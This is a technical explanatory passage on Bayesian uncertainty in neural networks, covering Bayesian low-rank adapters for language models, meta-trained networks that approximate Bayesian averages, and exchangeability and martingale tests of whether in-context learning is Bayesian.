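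As with the fair coin and the trick coin, two methods can give the same probabilities for each label but different probabilities for the whole set. Disagreement between sampled networks improves the joint score only if it matches the real possibilities. If one network is certain that ten labels are all 1 and the other is certain that they are all 0, their average has an infinite loss when the labels turn out to be mixed.

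Several of the most popular Bayesian methods did poorly on joint predictions, which cover sets of labels, while some alternatives did well. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports that after tuning, all the methods scored about the same on single labels and differed only on joint predictions. It proposes the *epinet*, a small extra network that takes the main network's internal features and a random number as input. Changing the random number changes the prediction, much as switching to another member of an ensemble would. The epinet gave better joint predictions than the alternatives with less computation. To do well with little data, ensembles needed a fixed random function added to each member's trained one, which keeps the members' predictions different where there is no evidence.

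Osband and colleagues also tested the methods on a *bandit* problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses between options and sees the reward only for the one it picked. Success depended strongly on the quality of joint predictions but had no significant link to the quality of single ones. This is a good reason to prefer the joint score when a system has to decide what to find out next. However, the tasks are small and artificial, and *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the testbed as a "sanity check" for methods that must still be shown to work elsewhere.

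### Language models and their adapters

Language models have billions of weights, so even an ensemble of ten means ten times the training cost. Researchers therefore usually treat only a small addition to the model as uncertain. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, is a cheap way to train an existing model for a particular task. It leaves a layer's original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

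$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so the two matrices, which form an *adapter*, contain 65,536 weights in total. The Bayesian average is then taken only over adapters, weighted by their posterior given the task's training data.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) applies the Laplace approximation to a trained adapter. On Meta's Llama2-7B, the adapter has about 6 million weights, so the full curvature matrix would have about 36 trillion entries. The method approximates this matrix with products of smaller ones. It then treats the model's output scores as a linear function of the adapter's weights near their trained values, so a bell curve over the weights gives a bell curve over the scores.

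Variational versions learn the spread during training. *BLoB* (2024) fits an independent bell curve to every entry of $A$. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) puts a distribution on just one number per rank, which adds only about 1,000 parameters. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) switches whole ranks on and off at random.

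*Training-free Bayesianization*, a method from 2024, skips the extra training. It adds random noise to a finished adapter and raises the noise level until performance on a reference dataset drops by more than a tolerance the developer chooses. This weakens the link to Bayes' rule, because the width of the distribution over weights depends on that tolerance as well as on the evidence.

The reported gains are sometimes large. A common measure is *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on models with 7 to 30 billion weights, its method at best reduced this error by 84% and log loss by 76% compared with ordinary LoRA. Training took about 1.2 times as long.

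In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary adapter on a small set of questions from Winogrande, a test of common sense with two possible answers per question. Accuracy rose from 51% to 76%, but log loss worsened from 1.66 to 2.61 (in natural logarithms) because the adapted model gave far too much probability to its wrong answers. Giving both answers 50% every time would have scored 0.69.

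In the same benchmark, a much simpler fix often worked as well. *Temperature scaling* divides all of a model's output scores by one number, which a developer chooses using held-out questions with known answers. (This temperature acts on the outputs, not on the posterior.) On a standard science quiz, it was competitive with two leading Bayesian methods for models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Samplawski and co-authors recommend temperature scaling for anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier. Their recommendation is somewhat more credible because several of them, including Samplawski, had developed one of the Bayesian methods in the benchmark.

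The Bayesian adapters were most useful when data were scarce. On Winogrande, they had better uncertainty scores than ordinary adapters with small training sets, but the advantage faded as the sets grew, as one would expect, since more data reduces uncertainty about the adapter's weights. When the researchers added heavy noise to medical scans, ordinary adapters stayed confident in their wrong answers, while most of the Bayesian ones became much less certain. Temperature scaling again did about as well as the Bayesian adapters.

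The Bayesian methods showed their clearest benefit in active learning. The researchers started with 10 labelled examples of a task that matches graphs to formulas, and repeatedly added the 10 that looked most informative. For the Bayesian methods, they chose examples by mutual information. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace reached a lower log loss than the ordinary adapters. Temperature scaling can't separate a question that the model finds ambiguous from one that it has too little data to answer, because it works with a single set of output scores. The Bayesian methods can, but they take more computing time, since most of them run the whole model ten times for each answer.

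### The uncertainty left in the original weights

All these methods treat $W_0$ as known exactly. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) calls the resulting distribution over the full weights "degenerate", meaning that it has no spread in some directions. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 8, *BLoB* allows variation in at most 32,768 of the 16.8 million directions, or 0.2%. The posterior gives probability zero to all other weights, including any other $W_0$ that fits the pretraining text equally well.

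This matters most for facts that a model learned before it was adapted. Suppose a developer trains an adapter on 500 legal questions, and a user asks for the obscure clergyman's birth year. The legal questions contain no evidence about him, and the answer 1848 comes from $W_0$. If $W_0$ fixes that answer firmly, all ten sampled adapters will repeat it, and their agreement will not indicate how much evidence the pretraining text contained. If the samples give different years, small changes to the weights can alter the answer, which is at best an indirect sign of missing evidence.

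An average that covered this uncertainty would need several versions of $W_0$. The direct way to get them is to pretrain several models from different random starting weights, and each run takes as much compute as the original.

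## Training a network to output the Bayesian prediction

One way to get a Bayesian average from neural networks is to draw many settings of the weights. Another is to train a single network to output the average directly. This takes *meta-training*, which means training one network on data from many tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new task from the examples in its input, while its weights stay fixed. Language models adapt in a similar way when the prompt includes a few solved examples, which researchers call *in-context learning*.

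### The best predictor is the average

Suppose a programmer picks a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and tosses it 100 times. She repeats this with millions of new coins, then trains a network to predict each toss from the earlier tosses of the same coin. The network receives the results but never the biases, and training minimises its log loss.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, worked out what the best possible network would output. Let $P(\theta)$ be the prior probability of drawing task $\theta$, which here is a coin, and let $P(x \mid \theta)$ be the probability that this task produces the sequence $x$. The network gives the sequence a probability $\pi(x)$, the product of its successive predictions. Its expected log loss is

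$$L(\pi) = -\sum_\theta P(\theta) \sum_x P(x \mid \theta) \log_2 \pi(x) = -\sum_x P(x) \log_2 \pi(x)$$

where $P(x) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)$ is the Bayesian average over tasks. The second step works because the loss depends on the sequence and not on which task produced it. Adding and subtracting $\log_2 P(x)$ splits the loss in two:

$$L(\pi) = \underbrace{-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{\pi(x)}}_{\text{relative entropy}}$$

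The entropy is the same for every network. The relative entropy is never negative and is zero only if $\pi(x) = P(x)$ for every sequence $x$. The best possible predictor is therefore the Bayesian average, and its forecast of each toss is the Bayesian predictive distribution.

A trick coin with two identical faces shows how the loss splits into entropy and relative entropy. Two tosses give either two heads or two tails, each with probability one half, so the entropy is 1 bit. A network that forecasts 50% heads for both tosses has a loss of 2 bits, and the extra bit is the relative entropy. To remove it, the network has to forecast 50% heads for the first toss and then give 100% to the same face on the second.

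In the example of coins with random biases, the training sequences with 5 heads in the first 32 tosses come from coins with different biases. Biases near 0.16 are common among them because such coins often start this way. Across these sequences, the next toss lands heads 6/34 of the time, so a network that minimises log loss must output about 0.176 at that point. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule or calculate a posterior, because the training sequences already occur in the right proportions. The computation needed for the averaging is done during training, and each prediction afterwards takes a single pass through the network. Researchers call this *amortised* inference.

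Ortega's group tried this with a very small LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory. They trained the 20-unit network on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. The exact Bayesian forecast depends only on the numbers of heads and tails so far, so a head followed by a tail should leave the memory in the same state as a tail followed by a head. When plotted, the memory states formed nearly the same grid as the pairs of counts. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues extended the comparison to several prediction and bandit tasks. They found that a meta-trained network and the optimal Bayesian agent could each approximately simulate the other, so the similarity extended to the structure of their computation.

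A real network outputs the Bayesian prediction in the theorem only if it is large enough to represent the average and has enough memory to hold everything relevant about the sequence so far. Training must also reach the minimum loss, on enough sequences for the measured loss to match the expected loss. Finally, the tasks people give the network must come from the same prior as the training tasks. For example, the coin network has learned a uniform prior and will apply it even to an ordinary coin, for which Beta(50, 50) would be more sensible.

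Ortega and colleagues warn that on sequences longer than those in training, a network's accuracy depends on how well it happens to generalise. In the experiments reported in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), every type of network predicted worse beyond the training length. A program that applied Bayes' rule explicitly would not have this limit.

### Networks trained on invented datasets

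A *prior-data fitted network*, introduced by Samuel Müller and colleagues in 2022, applies the theorem to whole datasets. Developers write a program that generates datasets, each with its own rule connecting inputs to answers. They train a transformer to read the labelled rows of a dataset and predict the answer for a new row. The trained network can take a real table, such as measurements and diagnoses for a few hundred patients, and output probabilities for a new patient without any training on that table.

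Aswadi and colleagues describe TabPFN, a network of this type, as the current state of the art for classifying rows and predicting numbers in small tables of real data. This is good evidence that an invented prior can be useful in practice, but weaker evidence that the network's outputs equal a Bayesian average. Nobody knows the true prior for real tables, so nobody can compute the exact answer to compare with the outputs.

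The prior is also fixed once training ends. A hospital that knows its patients are unusual would have to retrain the network to account for this. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, let the user supply the prior as examples. Their transformer takes as input 20 complete datasets of 50 points each from related tasks, followed by the dataset of interest. In one test, each answer was a weighted sum of eight inputs plus noise. The weights varied from task to task around a common mean, and the network had to infer that mean from the 20 datasets.

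The reference method was a sampler that used the correct equations and inferred only the unknown numbers. When the common mean lay in the training range of −8 to 8, the network's predictions were almost identical to the sampler's, and the network was orders of magnitude faster.

Outside that range, the network did better than the sampler when there were few data points. The sampler's prior gave those means zero probability, so it could not infer them from any amount of data. The network was not trained on such means either, but it only approximates the Bayesian average, so it need not rule them out. Zhu and co-authors suspect that it extrapolated. Departing from the ideal helped here, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that in general.

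### Random programs as training data

In meta-training, the process that generates the tasks sets the prior. A programmer can therefore get a bounded version of Solomonoff's prior by running random programs and training a network on their output. Grau-Moya and colleagues did this with BrainPhoque, a small language they built for this use. Its seven instructions move along a row of memory cells, change the number in a cell, jump to another part of the program or print a symbol. Each program was limited to 1,000 steps, 200 cells and 256 printed symbols from an alphabet of 17.

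Most random programs print nothing interesting. The researchers got 137 times as many interesting programs by choosing instructions with unequal probabilities. They proved that this sampling, like tossing a biased coin, still produces a universal prior under mild conditions, though for a different universal machine.

The experiments compared plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, recurrent networks with a stack or a tape as extra memory, and transformers, each in three sizes. Each training run used about 64 million sequences.

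Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's exact predictions, so the researchers also trained the networks on a simpler source with context of varying length, for which context tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian average. On 6,000 new sequences, the largest transformer matched the total loss of context tree weighting, and the largest LSTM came very close. In one plotted example, the transformer's forecasts nearly matched the optimal ones at every bit. This is the study's best evidence that ordinary training can find a Bayesian average over a very large number of rules.

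For sequences generated by random programs, the researchers could compare the networks' loss only with an upper limit. To calculate it, they took the program behind each sequence, deleted instructions that cancelled out, and computed minus the logarithm of its prior probability. All the networks had a loss below this limit, although they had no access to the programs. A true Bayesian average is also certain to have a loss below the limit, but the limit is loose, so the comparison doesn't show how far the networks were from the ideal. Their losses were higher on sequences from longer programs, as expected from Solomonoff's theory.

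Grau-Moya's team then tested the networks on 15 tasks they had not trained on, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers benefited most from training on random programs, but the gain in accuracy was small. LSTMs benefited most from training on the source with varying context. The researchers conclude that random programs contain patterns that transfer to other domains. The small gain supports that conclusion but nothing stronger, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee Solomonoff's universality.

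A clearer failure appeared when networks trained on sequences of 256 symbols were tested on sequences of 1,024. LSTMs performed best on the source with varying context, while the transformers that had matched the optimum at 256 symbols predicted poorly. Solomonoff's guarantee covers an endless series of predictions, so a network that fails on longer sequences lacks a large part of the ideal.

A transformer also performs a fixed number of sequential steps for each symbol, whereas a program may need 1,000 steps to produce its output. A network would need about 1,000 layers to copy that program step by step. Transformers can sometimes use shortcuts, and writing out intermediate steps gives a model more steps, but a small network that does neither cannot reliably compute the result of a long calculation.

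### Small gaps and rare tasks

No real network reaches the minimum exactly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, asked how much of the Bayesian guarantee remains when training stops slightly short. Let $\eta$ be the network's remaining relative entropy, that is, the number of bits by which its expected loss over a whole sequence exceeds the minimum. They measure error as Solomonoff's theorem does, by the total expected squared error. For a task with prior weight $w$, they prove that

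$$\text{total expected squared error} \;\le\; 1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

where 1.1 is a rounded constant. Suppose a task has a weight of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. With perfect training the bound is about 22. If the network falls short by only a thousandth of a bit, $\eta/w$ is about 1,049 and the bound rises to nearly 1,200.

A predictor can come very close to the ideal expected loss in training and still predict badly on a rare task. Suppose the rare task always produces the same sequence of bits, and its opening is so distinctive that the Bayesian average gives it a probability of about $2^{-20}$. Take a perfect predictor and change it so that, for each of the 1,048 bits after this opening, it gives a 50% chance of a 1. Each changed forecast adds at most one bit of loss, but only about one training sequence in a million begins this way, so the expected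 loss per sequence rises by at most $1{,}048 \times 2^{-20}$, which is just under 0.001 bits. On the rare task, the ideal predictor would be nearly certain of each of these bits, so each 50% forecast adds about 0.5 to the squared error, for a total of about 524.

Li and Teng show that an error of order $\eta/w$ is possible for infinitely many tasks under the universal prior, so no better proof could remove the term. They also show that a low loss can't rule out a network like the spoiled one, but they don't show that ordinary training produces such networks.

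The network's average error over tasks, weighted by the prior, however, exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most $\eta \ln 2$, or 0.0007 in this example. Both results hold for the spoiled predictor, because an error of 524 on a task with a weight of $2^{-20}$ adds only 0.0005 to the average. A benchmark that mostly samples common tasks would probably miss this error.

Users rarely choose tasks with the same frequencies as the training data. Suppose that under the users' prior, no task is more than $C$ times as likely as it was in training. Li and Teng prove that the average error then exceeds that of the ideal predictor for the new prior by at most

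$$\ln 2\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C} + \sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2$$

This gives developers a reason to add examples of important but rare tasks. If one family of tasks makes up 1% of training, $C$ is 100 for users who care only about that family, and with $\eta = 0.001$ the limit is about 5.8, however rare the family was before. The calculation assumes that training on the new mixture gets as close to its minimum as training on the old one did.

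The same formula applies to a change of universal machine. If program lengths on two machines never differ by more than 10 bits, $C$ can be as large as $4^{10}$, or about a million, and the limit is about 940. If they differ by 100 bits, the formula gives no useful limit. A network trained on one machine's programs may therefore approximate another machine's prior poorly, even if the two machines are equally good in theory.

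Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, and say they checked them. Readers can verify the spoiled-predictor argument with a few lines of arithmetic. Applying the results to language models is harder, because a developer can measure a model's loss on human text, but nobody knows the entropy of that text. The gap $\eta$ is therefore unknown, though over a long document it is surely much larger than a thousandth of a bit. Questions about obscure clergymen are rare, so a model with an excellent average loss could still give badly wrong probabilities on them.

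### Which prior the network learns

In the coin example, every training sequence came from a new coin. In many experiments, researchers instead draw a fixed set of tasks at the start and reuse them. The theorem then implies that the best network's prior contains only those tasks. If a network trains only on coins that land heads 30% or 80% of the time, its ideal output after 50 heads and 50 tails is 30%, the same as for the forecaster who considered no other coins. Someone who wants the network to work on new coins would prefer 50%.

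*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with two exact Bayesian predictors. The *memorising* predictor has a prior over the tasks in the training set, and the *generalising* predictor has one over the whole distribution those tasks came from. In one of three settings, each task was an urn with several types of ball in unknown proportions. The memorising predictor infers which training urn the balls probably came from. The generalising predictor counts the balls of each type and adds one to each count, as in Laplace's formula.

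Transformers trained on few urns ended up close to the memorising predictor, while those trained on many ended up close to the generalising one, even though memorising would have given them a lower training loss. Allan Raventós and colleagues had reported this change in 2023, and researchers call the point where it happens the *task-diversity threshold*. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network first generalises and then switches to memorising as training continues, which is called *transient generalisation*. A developer who trains for longer to reduce the loss may therefore get a network that is worse on new tasks.

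Wurgaft's group explains both effects with a second application of Bayes' rule, this time to the choice between the two predictors:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{generalising})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the training loss is for memorising than for generalising. $\Delta K$ is the extra complexity of memorising, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. Early in training the complexity term is larger, so the network generalises. The loss term grows with $N$ and can eventually exceed the complexity term, at which point the network switches to memorising. Adding tasks delays the switch because the memorising predictor has to store them all, which increases $\Delta K$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the ratio of $\Delta K$ to $\Delta L$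 would quadruple the number of steps before the switch.

The formula has three adjustable constants, $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and one inside $\Delta K$. The researchers fitted them to part of the results and used them to predict the rest. In the regression setting, the weighted average of the two predictors accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformers' outputs. Larger networks memorised more readily, so their fitted penalty for complexity was smaller.

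Some researchers had described generalising networks as non-Bayesian because their predictions aren't optimal for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether a network is Bayesian depends on the assumptions, and that generalising is the Bayesian choice for a learner whose prior favours simple predictors. A suitable prior can make almost any behaviour look Bayesian, but their account is still informative because it predicts thousands of outputs with only three constants. However, they studied small networks in settings with only two serious candidate predictors, and a language model could mix many more.

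A network's prior depends on the network's size and the length of training as well as on the training data, so interpreting its confidence requires considering all three.

### Two sources of error

When a network predicts a number from the examples in its prompt, its error can come from a bad approximation to the Bayesian average or from a shortage of examples. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate these sources. If $f$ is the unknown true value, $\bar f$ its posterior mean given the prompt, and $m$ the network's output, then the expected squared error is

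$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - m)^2\big] = \underbrace{(m - \bar f)^2}_{\text{Bayes gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f - \bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}$$

The bias of the earlier coin, which landed heads in 5 of 32 tosses, has a posterior mean of 0.176 and a variance of 0.0042. If a network outputs the best single fit, 0.156, the Bayes gap is 0.0004 and the total error is 0.0046. Perfect training would remove only the Bayes gap, which is less than a tenth of the total error. The rest is epistemic uncertainty about the coin, which only more tosses can reduce.

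The split holds for any network, but Wakayama and Suzuki's upper limit on the Bayes gap applies to a simplified transformer that gives every example in the prompt equal weight. The limit falls with more training prompts and more examples per prompt. They tested this on a more standard transformer, using a mixture of linear and non-linear problems for which they could calculate the exact average. A formula that used both numbers explained 91% of the variation in the Bayes gap, while formulas that used only one explained 3% or less.

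They also prove that uncertainty about the type of problem disappears exponentially fast as examples arrive, if each example favours the true type on average. In their experiment, the transformer did nearly as well after a few examples as a Bayesian predictor given the type. The remaining uncertainty was about the particular problem, and it falls more slowly.

If the inputs in use differ from those in training, the Bayes gap can grow in proportion to the difference. The posterior variance depends only on the task the network is given. Wakayama and Suzuki suggest that language models train on so much text that essentially only the posterior variance remains of the error. Li and Teng's results give reason to doubt this for unusual questions, because the Bayes gap is also an average over tasks and may be tiny even if the network makes large errors on a few rare ones.

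### Predicting text and predicting truth

For a language model, the training sequences are documents, and the tasks are whatever produced them, including the writer, the subject and the occasion. The theorem still applies, so the best possible predictor of human text gives each continuation the probability that people would write it, which may differ from the probability that it is true. Grau-Moya and colleagues count it as an advantage that people wrote the training data, since the data then resemble the tasks people want done, but it is also why the two probabilities can differ.

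More evidence can make even an ideal predictor less likely to give a correct answer. Suppose a quiz question appears equally often in reference works, where 95% of answers to such questions are correct, and in careless forum posts, where 40% are. With no other information, the ideal predictor gives the correct answer a probability of 67.5%. Now suppose the document already contains wrong answers to two other questions. Two errors have a probability of 0.36 in a forum post and 0.0025 in a reference work, so the predictor correctly infers that the document is almost certainly a forum post and lowers the probability of the correct answer to about 40%.

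The effect is different for the obscure clergyman's birth year. People who write about him usually have a source in front of them, so they state the year and seldom write that they don't know it. If the training text doesn't contain the year, an ideal predictor will therefore give very little probability to "I don't know", and a program that picks one of the predictor's likely continuations will print a specific year in a biographer's confident style. The low probability of that particular year indicates that the knowledge is missing, but a reader who sees only the sentence can't see the probability.

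## Testing whether a network's predictions are coherent

A network that gives heads a 17.6% chance after 5 heads in 32 tosses might have the posterior Beta(6, 28) for the coin's bias, or it might assign probability 1 to a bias of 6/34. A researcher can find out which by giving the network more tosses, real or invented, and recording how its prediction changes. If the predictions are consistent with each other in a particular way, the researcher can reconstruct a prior and a posterior from them without looking at the network's weights.

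### Sequences whose order doesn't matter

A predictor treats a sequence as *exchangeable* if reordering the items does not change the probability it gives to the whole sequence. Under Laplace's formula, heads-heads-tails has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and heads-tails-heads has 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. Each prediction depends on the earlier tosses, but the order of the tosses does not affect the product.

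Around 1930 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every predictor of this kind is a Bayesian average, whether or not its designer intended one. If a predictor treats coin sequences of every length as exchangeable, there is a single distribution $\pi$ over biases such that any particular sequence of $n$ tosses with $k$ heads has the probability

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}\, d\pi(\theta)$$

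The distribution $\pi$ acts as the prior, so a network can have a prior even if nobody wrote one into it.

The condition has to hold for sequences of every length. Suppose a box contains one card marked "heads" and one marked "tails", and someone draws both. The two possible orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable, but they never match. Two tosses of a coin match at least half the time on average, whatever the prior over its bias, so no such prior can describe the box.

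Whether the order of observations should affect a prediction depends on the data. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, describe a trial of a headache drug with 100 patients. Halfway through, the company uses a language model to simulate the remaining 50 patients many times, based on the results so far, and uses the average outcome to decide whether to continue. The design of the trial ensures that the order of the patients carries no information, so the forecast shouldn't depend on it. Order should matter when forecasting daily temperatures, because yesterday's temperature is a better guide to tomorrow's than last month's temperatures are.

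### The martingale property

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers still in the prompt. It now gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%. If it would give A 70% after answering A and 45% after answering B, its average next probability for A is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60, the same as now. If those two figures were 90% and 40%, the average would be 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.70. Its probability for A would then rise by 10 percentage points on average, even though it had received nothing except its own output.

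The *martingale property* rules out such drift. If $p_n(A)$ is the probability that a predictor gives to A after $n$ answers, then for any number of further steps $k$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_{n+k}(A) \mid \text{first } n \text{ answers}\big] = p_n(A)$$

where the average covers everything the predictor might output in between. The word comes from gambling, where a martingale is a fair game, in which a player's expected future wealth equals her present wealth.

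If a predictor is exchangeable, the probability it gives an answer A now always equals the average of the probabilities it would give A after each possible next answer, weighted by how probable each next answer is. This is because swapping the next answer with the one after it doesn't change their joint probability, so A is equally probable in both positions, and its probability in the later position is that weighted average.

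A predictor that fails the martingale test doesn't treat the items as exchangeable, but passing the test doesn't prove that it does. For example, a predictor might start at 50% for heads, move to 80% if the first toss lands heads or 20% if it lands tails, and never change again. The average of 80% and 20% is 50%, so the martingale property holds. But the predictor gives tails-tails-heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08 and heads-tails-tails only 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. Under exchangeability these would be equal, because both sequences contain one head and two tails.

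A language model's next-token probabilities always multiply into one consistent distribution over texts, even if the model fails the martingale test. For example, when people invent "random" coin tosses, they switch between heads and tails too often, so an ideal predictor of such text would expect tails after a run of heads. It would violate the martingale property and still be exactly Bayesian about what people write. Falck and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a model which fails isn't following "any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". The test is informative about a model's view of a coin only if the model has good reason to treat the tosses as exchangeable, for example because the prompt explains where they come from.

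### Where long runs settle

In 1949 Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that stays between fixed limits, as a probability does, converges with probability 1. So if a predictor with the martingale property keeps extending a sequence with its own outputs, its predictions will settle at some value. Another run from the same starting point may settle at a different value. In 2023 Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker proposed using the distribution of these final values as a posterior, which they called the *martingale posterior*.

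The spread of the martingale posterior measures epistemic uncertainty, because it shows how far predictions would move with further data drawn from the predictor itself. The uncertainty that remains once a run has settled is aleatoric. For the predictor that moves to 80% or 20% after one toss, half the runs settle at 80% and half at 20%, so the martingale posterior gives those two values equal probability.

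If a predictor is an exact Bayesian with a uniform prior, runs that start from 5 heads in 32 tosses settle at different values, which follow a Beta(6, 28) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.064. If the predictor is instead certain that the bias is 6/34, every run settles at 0.176. We can therefore tell from long runs which of the two beliefs a predictor has.

### Sampling a network's prior and posterior

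In 2020, Sandra Fortini and Sonia Petrone introduced a method for putting this idea into practice, which is now called *predictive Monte Carlo*. Aswadi and colleagues used it on small transformers trained on sequences of known origin, for which the ideal output is a Bayesian average. They gave one network the 32 tosses with 5 heads, had it generate 450 more one at a time, and calculated the share of heads in all 482. Repeating this 1,000 times gave 1,000 draws from the network's implicit posterior. Starting from an empty prompt gave draws from its implicit prior. The posterior draws closely followed Beta(6, 28), and the prior draws closely followed the uniform prior used in training.

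Runs of 450 tosses are long enough here to approximate infinite ones. With exact Bayesian forecasts, the shares of heads would have a standard deviation of 0.062, close to the ideal 0.064. With forecasts fixed at 6/34, the standard deviation would be only 0.017, all from chance in the generated tosses.

The same procedure works for other tasks if each completed sequence gives an estimate of whatever differs between tasks. Aswadi and colleagues tried it on three kinds of task.

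| Setting | What differs between tasks | Estimate from each completed sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | Proportions of 12 types of ball | Share of each type |
| Regression | Eight weights that turn inputs into a noisy answer | Weights that fit the pairs best |
| Markov chains | Chances of moving from each of 10 states to the next | Share of each type of move, slightly smoothed |

In a *Markov chain*, the next state depends on the current one, so the states in a sequence aren't exchangeable. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a version of de Finetti's theorem for chains in 1980. It requires that the probability of a sequence depend only on its starting state and the number of moves of each type, and that every state keep recurring.

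When training used only eight tasks (for urns and regression) or four (for chains), the implicit prior matched those tasks. Given a sequence from one of them, the implicit posterior matched that of the memorising predictor, whose prior covers only the training tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, the posterior moved towards that of the generalising predictor. Earlier researchers had found this task-diversity threshold by comparing predictions.

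The match was loosest for the chains. A chain has 90 free numbers to infer, compared with 11 for an urn, but the networks for the two settings were about the same size. The reference calculation also left out the small amount of information in the starting state, which matters when a prompt contains only eight states.

Comparing predictions can miss a difference in beliefs because many posteriors have the same mean. For the urns, the threshold didn't appear in the gap between the network's predictions and those of the two reference predictors on prompts of 16 balls, but it did appear in the sampled posteriors. This favours sampling, although the two measures also covered different parts of the network's behaviour, since the predictions came from the first 16 balls and the sampled sequences ran to 255. If the network has the martingale property, the average of the sampled proportions must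 equal its prediction after ball 16, so comparing the two would be a useful further check.

In one regression case, a network trained on eight tasks received data from a new one, and the sampled posterior matched neither reference. The network's predictions may reflect some third belief, or they may be too inconsistent for the samples to represent any belief. Aswadi and colleagues say they don't know which explanation is right. When the samples match a known posterior, the match is good evidence that the method worked, but users can't make that check where they would most want the method, on problems where nobody can calculate the answer.

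The method still works without a strict martingale if the expected drift fades fast enough for its total to stay finite, but even this is hard to check. According to Aswadi and colleagues, Thomas Nagler and David Rügamer found that TabPFN, the network for small tables, fails the martingale test. A different team found that it also departs from a weaker condition, yet its uncertainty ranges contained the true value about as often as they should. A third team tested TabPFN on another weaker condition, but the tests needed so many samples that they remain inconclusive.

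### Drift in language models

Language models are harder to test because nobody chose their prior. Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in three experiments, using artificial data from simple, known sources such as coin tosses and numbers drawn from a bell curve. They gave the model some data, had it generate more, and checked whether its average prediction stayed the same.

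The martingale property held over short continuations, so Falck and colleagues could estimate the martingale posterior, but it differed from the posterior of a reference Bayesian model. Over longer continuations the predictions drifted. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data as it should in Bayesian learning. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. They call the drift "introspective hallucination" because a model's predictions change when its own output is added to its input.

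In the drug trial, the forecast could then depend on whether the company generates patient 51 or patient 100 first. The company would also lose its basis for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Without the martingale property, the spread of long runs might come from drift, so the company couldn't use that spread to judge what it would learn from the other 50 real patients.

The models in this study are now several generations old. The sources were also very simple, which makes the failure more striking but means the study doesn't show how models behave on ordinary questions.

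### The cost of order

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail the exact test. They propose measuring how much log loss the failure adds. Let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction when the examples appear in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of the model's predictions over all orders. Writing KL for relative entropy, the extra loss from using one random order splits into two parts:

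$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q_g)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J$$

The term $J$ is the extra loss from using one order instead of the average, and it is never negative. Suppose the Bayesian prediction is 50%, and the model gives 40% with the examples in one order and 60% in the other. The average equals the Bayesian prediction, so the first term is zero. Either order alone has an extra loss of 0.029 bits, all of it from $J$.

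The researchers gave sequences of coin tosses to two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, one with 7 billion weights and one with 14 billion. They mixed 1% of equal odds into the predictions to prevent infinite losses. After 256 tosses, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for the smaller version and 0.011 bits for the larger. With four symbols instead of two, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

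These numbers are weak evidence of Bayesian behaviour, because after 256 tosses almost any sensible method predicts roughly the observed share of heads. The comparison is more informative after four items. For four symbols, the smaller model's order-averaged predictions were 0.12 bits away from the Bayesian ones and 0.88 bits from the observed frequencies, which give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared. The model gives unseen symbols some probability, as a Bayesian would. But adding one to every count matched the model's predictions about as well as the Bayesian reference, which adds a half, so the experiment doesn't identify a particular prior.

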